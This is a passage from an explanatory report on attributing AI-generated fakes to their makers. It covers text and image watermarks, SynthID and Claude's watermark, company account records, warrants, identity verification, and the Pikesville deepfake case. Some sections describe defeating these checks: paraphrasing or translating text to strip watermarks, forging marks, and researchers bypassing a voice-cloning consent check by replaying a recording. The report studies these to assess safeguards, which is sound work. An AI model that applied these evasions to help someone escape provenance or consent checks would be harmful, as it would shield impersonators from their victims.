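An encoder can slightly alter thousands of pixels in an image without anyone noticing. A reader can see every change to a text, so a text watermark has to use choices the model was going to make anyway. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* explains the difference in terms of *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. Images, audio and video have a lot of it, text has less, and computer code has less still. After "The capital of France is", the next word is so predictable that there is almost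 no room for a signal.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, worked out how much text it takes to name a user. They studied marks that leave the model's usual word probabilities unchanged. In the best case, naming one of N users takes a number of tokens (words or word fragments) of about

n ≈ log N / h

where h is the entropy rate, the average amount of free choice per token. To pick out one user from 1.2 billion, a decoder needs about 30 bits of information, because 30 yes-or-no answers can separate about a billion possibilities. If the text offers three bits of choice per token, ten tokens could be enough. If it offers half a bit, the decoder needs at least 60. Adding users is fairly cheap, since going from a million to 1.2 billion increases the required length by only about half.

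An innocent user's key might produce the same passage by chance, with a probability equal to that of the passage itself. A common phrase could therefore have come from many users' keys. The decoder identifies someone only if the passage is improbable enough to keep the total risk of identifying an innocent user below a chosen limit. A stricter limit requires a somewhat longer passage.

This is a theoretical minimum, and existing methods need considerably more text. Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the decoder knows the model's exact probabilities and that nobody has edited the text. Researchers don't yet know whether a mark that survives editing can come close to the same rate.

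They also ran an experiment on GPT-2, a small older model, using a method that makes the model favor a secretly chosen part of its vocabulary. The detector could reliably recognize marked text after about 28 tokens, however many users there were. Naming the user correctly half the time took 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 with about 268 million. With many users, some passages are therefore long enough for an investigator to tell that they came from the generator but too short to tell whose account produced them. Jiang and colleagues found no such gap for images because the strings they assigned to users were long and very different from one another, so an image that passed the threshold nearly always led to the right account.

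Li and colleagues show that when a watermark works by biasing the model's word choices, the user's identity and any other message share the same limited capacity. A company that also wanted to record the model version would therefore need a longer passage to identify the user.

### When several users combine their text

Suppose three members of a campaign team each use their own account to draft a fake letter from a hospital, then combine the best paragraphs. A decoder that treats the combined letter as one string will find a mixture of the three users' watermarks, and the closest match could be a fourth user who had nothing to do with the letter.

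Multi-user schemes are designed for this situation. Many use *fingerprinting codes*, which mathematicians developed to trace pirated copies. The company gives each user a codeword and hides its digits in successive stretches of text. The combined letter should still contain any digit that all three colluders share, and may contain either digit where theirs differ. The codewords are long and varied enough that the mixture should still match at least one colluder's codeword more closely than it would match an innocent user's by chance.

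The decoder is guaranteed to find at least one of the colluders and almost never name anyone else. It may not find all three, but a colluder who is caught may be willing to identify the others. As Li and colleagues note, the length of the codeword in a standard construction grows with the square of the number of colluders, so protection against three takes about nine times as many digits as protection against one.

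If every account had its own key, a detector would have to try hundreds of millions of keys to learn whether a passage was watermarked at all. In one multi-user design, the number of steps in this check grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. The company has to examine every user's codeword only if it wants to trace colluders.

### SynthID and Claude's watermark

The best-known text watermark in wide use is SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe how it works:

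1. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token as usual, and draws several candidates.
2. The secret key and the preceding tokens determine a score for each candidate. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
3. The candidates compete in knockout rounds, with higher scores winning, and the winner becomes the next token.
4. A detector with the same key later recalculates the scores. If their average is unusually high over a long passage, the text probably came from the model.

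The published method is zero-bit. Its detector returns a score for the passage and no account number.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of the same method to comply with European marking rules. The company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the mark contains no identifying information and that nobody can use it or its key to recover information about a user, an organization or a chat. It also states that a positive result means Claude was probably involved, but does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

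Anthropic has since extended the mark to many older models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, police, news media and fact-checkers. City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’* reports that OpenAI wanted to extend its provenance signals to text without committing to Anthropic's method, and that xAI, which makes Grok, was the only major language-model company that had not signed the European Code.

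Anthropic's announcement caused an unusually public dispute. Some users canceled their subscriptions, and a tool that supposedly removed the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, though its makers had published no evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues found four recurring complaints, the last two of which contradict each other: the mark made Claude's writing worse, it secretly identified users, it was easy to remove, and it was impossible to escape.

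Watermarking could in principle lower the quality of a model's output. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a model should always choose the best word it can. But these models already choose among likely words at random, and the watermark only changes where the randomness comes from. Nemecek and colleagues tested the published version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than rerunning the model with a different random seed. On programming problems, it had no measurable effect on one model, while the other solved 60.7% with the watermark and 63.8% without it.

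The same comparison was not possible on Claude because users cannot turn the watermark off. The complaint about secret identification is even harder to settle.

### Why outsiders cannot check for hidden identities

If a company uses SynthID-Text exactly as Google published it and gives each customer a separate key, it can test an anonymous letter with each key to find out which customer generated it. A company that uses a single key for all its customers can't identify the customer this way. Both companies can truthfully describe their mark as zero-bit, and neither adds a name or number to the text.

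Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test can distinguish these two arrangements, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can prove their case. They want independent auditors to examine how companies create, assign and store their keys, but no accredited body exists to do this yet. They present no evidence that either Google or Anthropic gives its customers separate keys.

Their claim that no outside test could work may be too strong. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on outputs from 16 accounts with separate keys, without giving it the keys or a detector. After training on up to 4,000 outputs per account, it matched new text from one watermarking method to the right account 73% of the time, versus about 6% for guessing. For an image method, it reached 91%. When all the accounts shared one key, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Outsiders could therefore, in principle,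 open several accounts and look for differences in their outputs.

ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* shows that people without the key can detect that a model uses SynthID-Text by sending the model carefully chosen queries. However, detecting a watermark is easier than telling two keys apart. Aremu and colleagues' text method changes the model's word probabilities. They expect methods that preserve those probabilities to reveal less, but they did not test this. Companies report using SynthID-Text in a setting that preserves the probabilities.

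Even a successful test would cover only the accounts the researchers opened, so it could not rule out a separate key for one customer who interested a government. For now, the public has to rely on Anthropic's statement, which is specific enough that a leak or a court case could show it to be false.

Account records can also reveal who generated a text, but Aremu and colleagues argue that records stay with the company, whereas a watermark made with a customer's own key travels with the text. If the company gave an agency its detector and list of keys for one investigation, the agency could keep identifying text those customers generated later, wherever it appeared. The company could limit this by changing keys regularly and destroying the old list, or by giving a group of customers the same key. Either measure would also make it harder to trace someone who commissioned a fake.

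### What editing does to the mark

Jiang and colleagues tested their image watermarks against compression, blurring, added noise, and changes in brightness and contrast. The watermarks survived moderate changes. Under JPEG compression, accuracy fell sharply only when the quality setting dropped below 40 out of 100, by which point the image had also lost quality.

Deliberate removal is more effective. An attacker who has the decoder can reduce successful attribution to zero without visibly damaging the image. One who can only submit images to a detection service and see the results can also defeat the mark, but in Jiang and colleagues' tests this substantially damaged the picture. The European and Californian rules encourage companies to offer detection tools, but each extra person with access might use the tool to test whether an attack has worked. Limiting the number of queries reduces this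 danger.

Text watermarks survive light editing but not thorough rewriting. According to Nemecek and colleagues, paraphrasing with another model greatly weakens the signal and translation removes it. They also cite a theoretical result that someone who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can eventually remove any watermark that doesn't harm quality. Some forgers may lack those abilities or not bother to try.

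Short passages are often a bigger problem than edited ones. In Nemecek and colleagues' test of SynthID-Text, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake recognized only 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code it did little better than chance. A trained detector might do better than the simple one they used, but identifying a user is harder than recognizing the generator.

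A text watermark has one advantage for telephone fakes: the pattern is in the words, so it could survive a cloned voice reading them aloud, provided that someone transcribed the call accurately. But the clip of the fake Biden call that Pindrop analyzed lasted 39 seconds, and the roughly 100 words that fit in that time would probably be too few to detect a watermark. Kramer also said that he wrote the script himself, and if so, it would have had no watermark. A watermark in the sound would not depend on who wrote the script, but Jiang and colleagues left audio and video for later work.

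### Forged marks

The false-match calculation covers only accidental matches. A forger who copies someone else's mark onto a fake can produce a nearly perfect match, and a longer string doesn't make that match more trustworthy.

The difficulty of forging a watermark depends on the method and on what the forger can see. Jiang and colleagues consider forgery easy for someone with full access to the marking system, but think such access is unlikely. To see whether outsiders could forge marks, they tested one known technique on three image watermarking methods, using 1,000 unmarked images. It failed every time, although earlier researchers had used it successfully against several other methods. This is limited reassurance, since a forger can choose among many techniques and needs only one to work. Imitating a particular user's mark is harder than imitating one that all users share. The forger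 needs enough of that user's marked output to learn from, which a person provides by regularly publishing AI images under her own name.

An innocent user can come under suspicion without any forgery. A thief may have used her account, or a stranger may have passed off her joke as news, as happened to the comedian. If she asks a chatbot to rewrite a colleague's letter, the new version would carry her watermark even though the content is his. In each case the software would correctly identify the account but not the person responsible for the deception.

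A user whose mark has been forged will find it hard to defend herself. The investigator has an apparent one-in-a-trillion match, and only the AI company can run the decoder or explain how it might have gone wrong. She can't show that she never made the image, and she may not know that a mark can be forged. Her best hope is that the company has kept a complete record of what her account generated and can show that the image is not in it.

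## Account records at AI companies

An AI company that keeps a full record of what its users generate can search that record for a fake, even one without a watermark. If the company finds the file, it can identify the account that generated it. Whether the search succeeds depends on what the company stores and how long it keeps those records.

### What a company can store

ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 24 November, lists the information that the company may collect from people who use its voice tools. Much of it could help an investigator:

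| Record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Name, email, phone number and address | Whatever the user typed, true or false |
| Payment details, held by a separate payment company | A cardholder |
| Network address, rough location and device identifiers | An internet subscriber, or other accounts used on the same device |
| Uploaded voice recording | Who could have had that recording |
| Script and finished audio | Whether this account produced the fake |
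| Times and manner of use | When the user made it |
| Identity document or proof of address, in some cases | A legal name |

The voice recording uploaded to make a clone can help identify who commissioned it, especially if few people had access to that recording. A voicemail from a landlord to his tenant, for example, narrows the search much more than a president's televised speech.

The policy doesn't cover people who use ElevenLabs' technology through another business, such as an app with a built-in voice generator. ElevenLabs may then know only the business, much as Lingo knew Life Corporation but not Kramer, and investigators have to ask the business about its customer.

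### Finding a fake among millions of files

The simplest search uses a hash, the kind of code that ties a Content Credential to its file. The company checks whether the investigator's copy has the same hash as any file it produced. A false match is practically impossible, but changing a single bit of the file prevents a match, so a recording of a phone call would never match. The files Carpenter emailed to Kramer might have matched if he had sent them exactly as he downloaded them.

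A similarity search tolerates such changes. It uses the kind of fingerprint that can recover a lost Content Credential. For audio, the fingerprint might describe the pitch and timing of the strongest sounds, as in music-recognition apps. The company has to keep either the audio or the fingerprints and decide how close a match must be.

The company can also search by wording. An investigator transcribes the fake, and the company looks for a distinctive phrase in the scripts that users typed in the preceding days. Scripts take up little storage, and the search works even with a poor recording if the words are clear. ElevenLabs' 100 years of audio in 12 months came to about 2,400 hours a day, or some 220,000 clips as long as the 39-second one that Pindrop analyzed. Nobody could listen to all that, but a computer could quickly search the scripts for "What a bunch of malarkey".

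A script search also needs a cut-off date, because anyone could generate the fake Biden call again once news organizations had published its text. For the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) about Speechify, another voice-cloning company, testers cloned Biden's voice and used it to recreate the robocall message. A search of Speechify's records for that script would now find the testers. For the New Hampshire calls, a sensible cut-off would be when Voice Broadcasting started dialing on 21 January 2024.

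ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, told Fortune (2024) that the company could trace everything it generated to a specific account. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, quotes a similar promise from ElevenLabs' safety policy. Neither statement explains the method or gives a success rate.

The reported suspension of the account behind the fake Biden audio is the best public evidence that the tracing works, but the report relies on the unnamed source who spoke to Murphy and colleagues. ElevenLabs told them it couldn't comment on specific incidents. A script search would explain how the company found the account within a week even though its classifier failed to recognize the phone recording. The company had only 40 employees at the time, five of whom handled content moderation, so it could probably trace a fake after a complaint more easily than catch one beforehand.

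### What voice-cloning companies ask of their users

Tracing a file to an account is much less useful if the user could open the account anonymously. ElevenLabs originally let anonymous users clone voices for free. It began requiring payment information in early 2023, after people circulated fake clips of public figures. In one clip, the actress Emma Watson appeared to read *Mein Kampf* (Fortune, 2023).

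In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published a study of six voice-cloning services. In his Senate testimony, *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), the organization's director of technology policy describes how researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio.

| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Needed to open an account and clone a voice |
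|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | More than a name and email address |
| Speechify | User ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | Name, email address or both |
| PlayHT | User ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | Name, email address or both |
| Lovo | User ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | Name, email address or both |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name, email address or both |
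| Resemble AI | Phrase recorded live | More than a name and email address |

The researchers easily cloned the voice on the four services that relied on a declaration. Descript and Resemble AI had real but weak safeguards. The researchers got around Resemble AI's live-recording rule by playing a recording from a computer, according to NBC Miami. IT Brew (2025) reports that Consumer Reports also considered Descript's consent statement easy to bypass.

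Descript made it harder to clone somebody else's voice but required only a name and email address. ElevenLabs did nothing to verify consent but required a credit card, which would have been more useful to an investigator. Custom cloning was free on four of the six services, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), so someone could have cloned a voice on one of them without leaving a payment record. Consumer Reports recommended that every company collect a credit card number, name and email address so that it could trace fraudulent audio to a user.

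ElevenLabs has since tightened its rules, at least on paper. As of late November 2026, its *Safety* page says that the company vets customers when they sign up, blocks clones of celebrities and other "high risk voices", and requires verification for Professional Voice Cloning. Under its privacy policy, the company may also ask people to record themselves to confirm that an uploaded voice is theirs. The safety page doesn't mention this check for instant clones, and a landlord or small-town mayor is less likely than a president to be on a list of blocked voices.

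Speechify now shows users a script to read, but the Consumer Federation of America found that the software accepted any words and that users could upload a file instead. Opening an account still required only an email address. The draft complaint, which law students at UCLA prepared for the Federation in July 2026, argues that fraudsters can therefore use Speechify without leaving a digital trail to a real person. This seems overstated, because the complaint also says that cloning requires a plan costing at least $19 a month, billed annually, which should normally leave a payment record. However, the card could be stolen, and the complaint describes ways around some of Speechify's paywalls.

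### How investigators get the records

An AI company can volunteer information about its users. ElevenLabs, for example, reserves the right to share personal information with police and regulators to stop or report illegal activity. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that carry or store people's communications may volunteer the contents. The Act predates generative AI services such as ChatGPT, and Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the law on access to AI records as unsettled.

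If the company doesn't volunteer the records, investigators need legal authority. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025), in force since January 2026, distinguishes three situations in its rules for American authorities:

- For information other than content, such as a subscriber's name, OpenAI requires a subpoena, court order or equivalent.
- For content, such as prompts and outputs, it requires a search warrant or equivalent.
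- In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, it may disclose information without either.

The content of an account is the best evidence that it produced a fake clip, but American police need probable cause to get a warrant before they can see that content. OpenAI also requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, and an investigator who has only the clip may be unable to do that.

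Victims can try to obtain account records through a civil lawsuit. OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas for user data and, where the law allows, notifies the user before disclosing it (OpenAI, 2026). This notice lets an innocent user object, but it also gives a guilty user time to destroy evidence held elsewhere.

Requests between countries usually take longer. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area through an Irish company, so German police investigating a German user may have to go through the Irish authorities. For users served by OpenAI's American company, foreign police may need to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to obtain the evidence. Some countries have agreements that let their authorities approach American companies directly, and OpenAI sometimes accepts a foreign order without a treaty request. ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services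 Act (DSA)* page lists a contact address and a representative in Warsaw for European authorities, but the company transfers users' data to the United States for storage.

Requests to OpenAI have increased quickly. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025, its equivalent report for late 2024, and Anthropic. Numbers in brackets show how many requests led to disclosure, where the company reported this.

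| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half, but these figures don't show how many concerned fakes. According to ConductAtlas (2026), ElevenLabs received only five government requests for information in 2025, which is few for such a popular voice-cloning company. Perhaps investigators rarely know which company's tool made a recording, or they find it easier to trace how the recording was distributed.

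### A warrant based on prompts

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data came from a child abuse investigation. US Homeland Security agents had been trying since 2019 to identify a suspected operator or moderator of at least 15 darknet forums, according to Heise's *Precedent*. While chatting with an undercover agent, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the responses. The agents then obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to search for the user who had entered those prompts.

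Brewster (2025) revealed the case in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* after a Maine court unsealed the warrant. Stanford CIS (2025) cautions that similar warrants may still be under seal. The case shows that investigators can start with a prompt and ask OpenAI for the account that entered it. It is weaker evidence that they needed the account data, because, according to Brewster, the agents seem to have identified the suspect from personal details he had told them.

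Investigators could use the same kind of search for the script of a cloned-voice message. It would work best with a long or unusual script. Many people might have typed a generic prompt such as "write an announcement that the bridge is closed", so a warrant for all their accounts would expose mostly innocent users.

### When the request comes too late

A warrant can't recover records that an AI company has deleted. Police can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek legal authority to obtain it, and can then ask for another 90 days. OpenAI warns that without such a request, it may not have kept the records.

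Evidence held by ElevenLabs could disappear quickly. According to its *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)* page, any customer can delete a recording through the API, which immediately removes the audio and text from the company's database. Backups last for up to 30 days, although moderation and debugging logs may retain some information for longer.

If these rules had applied in 2024 and Carpenter had deleted the fake Biden recording on 20 January, the day he made it, the last backup would have expired by 19 February. Investigators who acted on Pindrop's findings of 25 January would have had 25 days to ask ElevenLabs to preserve it. If they had first learned of ElevenLabs from Carpenter's interview on 23 February, they would have been four days too late, and any trace left at the company would have been in its logs.

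Some business customers leave even fewer records. In Zero Retention Mode, ElevenLabs doesn't keep the script or finished audio of an eligible request, and it restricts logging of the account's email address. The mode is meant for companies that handle sensitive information, such as banks and hospitals. It doesn't cover the website or the voice samples that users upload for cloning, so an investigator might find a clone of the victim's voice but no record of what the user made it say.

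ElevenLabs's privacy policy normally limits the storage of data the company generates about a person's voice to three years after their last interaction with the company. The policy gives no fixed period for most other records, so an investigator can't tell in advance how long they will be kept.

### What companies trace on their own initiative

AI companies also investigate misuse without waiting for the police. They can compare accounts that share devices, payment details or prompts, and then search social media for the content those accounts generated.

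OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) that it had banned accounts that mass-produced comments praising the president of the Philippines, and it linked the accounts to Comm&Sense, a marketing company. Anthropic reported in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) that a commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas for several clients. Anthropic inferred from the operators' requests that they had different clients, but it didn't name the clients. In both cases, the AI company learned more about the people producing the material than about whoever had paid for it.

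Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) instead started with hacking and influence groups that Google already tracked, many of them state-backed, and examined how they used Gemini. The names came from earlier investigations, not from the Gemini accounts. All three companies chose which cases to publish and how much evidence to show, so readers can't tell from their reports how often such attributions are wrong.

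In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people involved in a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that they had collected login credentials that its customers had left exposed online, used them to get into its AI service, and resold access along with instructions for making prohibited images. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Someone who looked only at the account records would have blamed the businesses whose credentials the network had stolen.

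The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on. According to Steven Masada's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), written for Microsoft, members then speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to protect criminal investigations. The announcement doesn't explain how Microsoft linked each alias to a person, and naming someone in a lawsuit doesn't prove the allegation.

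### Verified identities for generator accounts

One response to false names and stolen credentials is a know-your-customer rule that would require AI companies to verify users before letting them generate realistic fakes. The mildest version is Consumer Reports' proposal that voice-cloning companies collect a credit card number. A stricter one would require a passport or other government ID.

In a draft complaint, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, argues that offering voice cloning without verifying users' identities is already an unfair practice under American law. Under federal consumer law, a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid. Someone whose voice a stranger clones has usually never dealt with the company, so she can't protect herself. If the stranger's account is in a false name, she may also have nobody to sue.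 The argument is a good explanation of why the burden should fall on the company, which is the only party in contact with the person making the clone before the harm occurs. An identity check at that point also doesn't depend on an internet provider keeping its logs.

Even a verified account would identify only the person who made the content. If ElevenLabs had checked Carpenter's passport, it would have known his name but would have had no reason to know about Kramer. A sponsor can hire somebody who believes the job is legitimate, as the client in the bridge example did, or pay a stranger to open an account.

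Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told Fortune in 2023 that being able to track creators would not mitigate the harm from ElevenLabs' tool. A clip can do its damage before anyone traces it, but identifying its maker may still prevent that person's next fake.

The loss of anonymity is a harder objection to answer. A nurse who wants to expose neglect at her hospital might use a synthetic voice so that her manager won't recognize hers. If the AI company has a copy of her passport, the hospital could try to obtain her name with a civil subpoena. Satirists have a similar problem. ElevenLabs' rules in January 2024 allowed clones of public figures' voices if listeners could clearly tell they were parody. In a country that prosecutes people for mocking ministers, a list of verified users would help the police identify the satirist.

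Stored identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs through a contractor that handled appeals about users' ages. An AI company would hold such documents alongside much more revealing material. Pfefferkorn (2026) points out that a chatbot becomes more useful to its users as it remembers more about them, but also offers the police a more complete record of their lives. Private litigants want these records too. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) objects to the newspaper's demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a lawsuit.

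From 2007, South Korea applied a comparable rule to online comments, requiring large websites to verify the identities of people who posted. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two Korean services. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no significant reduction in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign websites.

An even easier alternative for makers of fakes is to run an open-weight model, which doesn't require using any website. Those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to switch, while the nurse might lack the equipment or skill. But Carpenter used a commercial service that required a credit card, even though alternatives existed. A verification rule would probably catch people who, like him, don't expect an investigation, but miss those who plan for one.

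### Revealing a name only under a court order

A company could limit the loss of anonymity by asking for identification only when someone clones another person's voice. The nurse could then use a stock voice without showing her passport, though the comedian would still need to identify himself.

A stronger protection is to separate users' names from their work:

1. A verification company checks the user's passport and gives her a random code.
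2. The AI company opens an account under that code and never learns her name.
3. If a fake appears, the AI company searches its records and finds the code.
4. A court decides whether the evidence justifies ordering the verification company to reveal the name.

If a separate verification company held the identity documents and the AI company held the scripts and recordings, a thief who broke into one company would not get the other's records. ElevenLabs already has some of this separation because it uses a separate payment processor, but it also asks users for their names.

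The verification company might still reveal names improperly. To prevent this, it could encrypt each name, divide the key among several institutions using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, and destroy its own copy of the key. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a secret line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The court, the AI company and a privacy regulator each receive one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through any single point, so one institution learns nothing about the key, but any two can draw the line and recover it. This would protect the user from one dishonest institution, but not from two acting together.

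Account holders' anonymity depends on when courts will order AI companies to identify them. American courts already face this question when someone sues an anonymous internet user. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required plaintiffs to try to notify the user and to produce enough evidence to support each part of their claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the user's right to speak anonymously. Under this test, a nurse could contest a hospital's request for her name without first revealing who she was, but the test would not help a satirist whose government controls the courts.

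## Cases solved by ordinary police evidence

Courts have convicted several people over deepfakes, mostly on evidence that police relied on long before AI, such as a payment, a statement to detectives or the phone number linked to an email account. The best-documented case began at a high school near Baltimore, five days before the New Hampshire robocall.

### The fake recording at Pikesville High School

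At about 10 p.m. on 16 January 2024, three employees of Pikesville High School in Maryland received an email from an address that police described as unfamiliar. In the attached recording, a man who sounded like the principal, Eric Eiswert, complained about "ungrateful Black kids", Black teachers and Jewish parents. Two of the recipients taught physical education. The third, athletic director Dazhon Darien, had made the recording and sent the email himself, according to facts that prosecutors later read out in court.

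According to Price (2024), who reported on the police's 17-page charging document, one of the two teachers sent the clip to a student and to several news organizations. The voice in the clip had named her as someone the school should never have hired. The student spread the clip on social media, and it went viral about half an hour after the email. The school system removed Eiswert from the school, and police guarded his house because of online threats.

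Darien was therefore the sponsor, the maker and the first distributor. The teacher and the student also distributed the clip, which might otherwise have stayed in three inboxes. Police accused only Darien of making it. If detectives had looked only for the person who made the clip go viral, they would have identified the student instead of Darien.

### Tying the email account to Darien

Detectives had a suspect on the day the clip began to circulate, when Eiswert told them he had never said those words, believed AI had produced them and thought Darien was responsible. Eiswert had spoken to Darien about not renewing his contract because of poor performance. He was also investigating Darien over school money, including $1,910 paid to Darien's roommate for helping to coach girls' soccer, which the roommate allegedly never did. Police concluded that Darien had made the recording in retaliation.

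Darien had a plausible motive, but he wasn't the only person at the school who had one. The teacher who forwarded the clip told detectives that she too was having professional problems with Eiswert and was not renewing her contract.

The email account, a Gmail address in the name of TJ Foust, narrowed the search much further. Darien told detectives he knew nobody by that name. According to WMAR, a Baltimore television station, he admitted "having issues" with Eiswert and sending the recording from his work email to someone he "shouldn't have", but denied any other involvement.

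Over two months, detectives subpoenaed records from Google, AT&T and T-Mobile. The account's recovery number, which Google uses to help a locked-out user get back in, belonged to Darien. A network address led to his grandmother, and WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI* adds that someone had opened the account at her home in Los Angeles. Someone trying to frame Darien might have entered his phone number in the account settings, but would also have needed access to his grandmother's internet connection on the other side of the country.

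The school's network records were much weaker evidence. A technician found that Darien had used OpenAI's tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on 18 and 19 December and again on 15 January, the day before the email. The dates are suggestive, but school staff could have had many ordinary reasons to use these general-purpose chatbots. They might have helped him write a script, but the logs did not show that he had cloned a voice. If, say, a third of the staff had used a chatbot that winter, treating chatbot use as evidence would have put all of them under suspicion.

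### What the audio experts added

Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated content in the recording. He also concluded that someone had edited it afterward and added background noise to make it more realistic.

Police also sought a second opinion. The Washington Times (2024) reports that an analysis from the University of California, Berkeley, supported the finding that the recording was not authentic. Price describes the second expert's conclusion slightly differently, saying that someone had manipulated the clip by joining several recordings together. An editor can do this without AI, so the second opinion is better evidence that the clip was fake than that AI generated it. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the county's police chief nevertheless told reporters that there was "conclusive evidence"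 against the recording's authenticity and that AI had generated it.

Neither analysis could identify the person who made the recording, but the case against Darien depended on showing that it was fake. If it had been genuine, the TJ Foust account would have shown only that he had leaked his boss's racist remarks under a false name, as a whistleblower might.

### The locked phone

Police searched Darien's home on 7 March 2024 and seized an iPhone, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville High athletic director faces federal child pornography charges*. They arrested him on 25 April, 100 days after the email, as he was boarding a flight to Houston. Airport officers had flagged his bag because of how he packed a gun, and then learned of the warrant for his arrest.

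Investigators needed nine months to get into his phone, as Segelbaum and Griffin (2025), in *‘Life will never be the same’*, report from the prosecutors' statement of facts. They found that Darien had:

- searched for "AI Voice Cloning";
- opened an account on a voice-cloning website and bought a subscription;
- uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023.

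They also found that Darien had uploaded audio files to his own Gmail account, including one named "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3". WMAR reports that he bought the cloning software through PayPal, that his browsing history linked its use to his home network address, and that his phone contained two recordings of the private conversation.

The uploaded conversation is probably the strongest evidence that Darien made the fake, because very few people could have had a recording of that meeting, whereas anyone could have cloned Eiswert's voice from a public speech. The payment and browsing history also made it hard to argue that he had only passed on someone else's work.

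The charges in April 2024 seem to have rested mainly on the distribution route, since Price's detailed summary of the charging document covers the email account, the motive and the school logs but not a voice-cloning account. However, WMAR quotes a description of the cloning service from charging documents, so detectives may have known about the service before they opened the phone. The generation route eventually led to the same man. The two routes were largely independent, because the records of the Foust account came from Google and telephone companies, while the evidence of cloning came from his phone, browsing history and PayPal.

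Neither WMAR nor Segelbaum and Griffin name the cloning company or mention any records from it. If the phone had stayed locked, detectives might have found the same upload and payment by getting a warrant for the company's account records, provided they knew which company to ask.

### The plea and the sentence

On 28 April 2025, Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations. A defendant who enters this plea does not admit guilt but accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict, and the court convicts him. The judge sentenced Darien to four months in jail. Prosecutors had asked for six, according to KTVZ, and dropped charges of theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness.

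Darien took a plea deal, so no jury heard the evidence or saw the audio experts cross-examined. His conviction is therefore weak evidence of how well the experts' methods would hold up at trial.

WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026) reports that a federal judge sentenced Darien to 20 years in prison in November 2026. The sentence was for sexually exploiting boys, not for the recording. Investigators had found evidence of those crimes when they searched his devices and online accounts.

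### Arrests in Spain and India

In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia whose face-swapping software had failed during a video call. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA que utilizaba* (2026) reports that he was using an AI "mask" to obtain electronic signature certificates. Anyone who holds such a certificate in another person's name can sign documents as that person, with legal effect.

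Police allege that the man made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). He allegedly held forged documents up to the camera under lighting that imitated their security features, and hid his network address with VPNs, which route traffic through another computer. His equipment included 24 devices and more than 320 phone lines, many registered under stolen identities, so tracing the lines could easily have produced his victims' names instead of his own.

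Then the software briefly stopped covering his face, and the camera recorded it. SC Media does not explain how police matched his face to a name. The case illustrates a difficulty for anyone who makes live fakes repeatedly. If the software failed visibly in 3% of calls, and each call were independent, someone who made 38 calls would have about a 69% chance of showing his face at least once.

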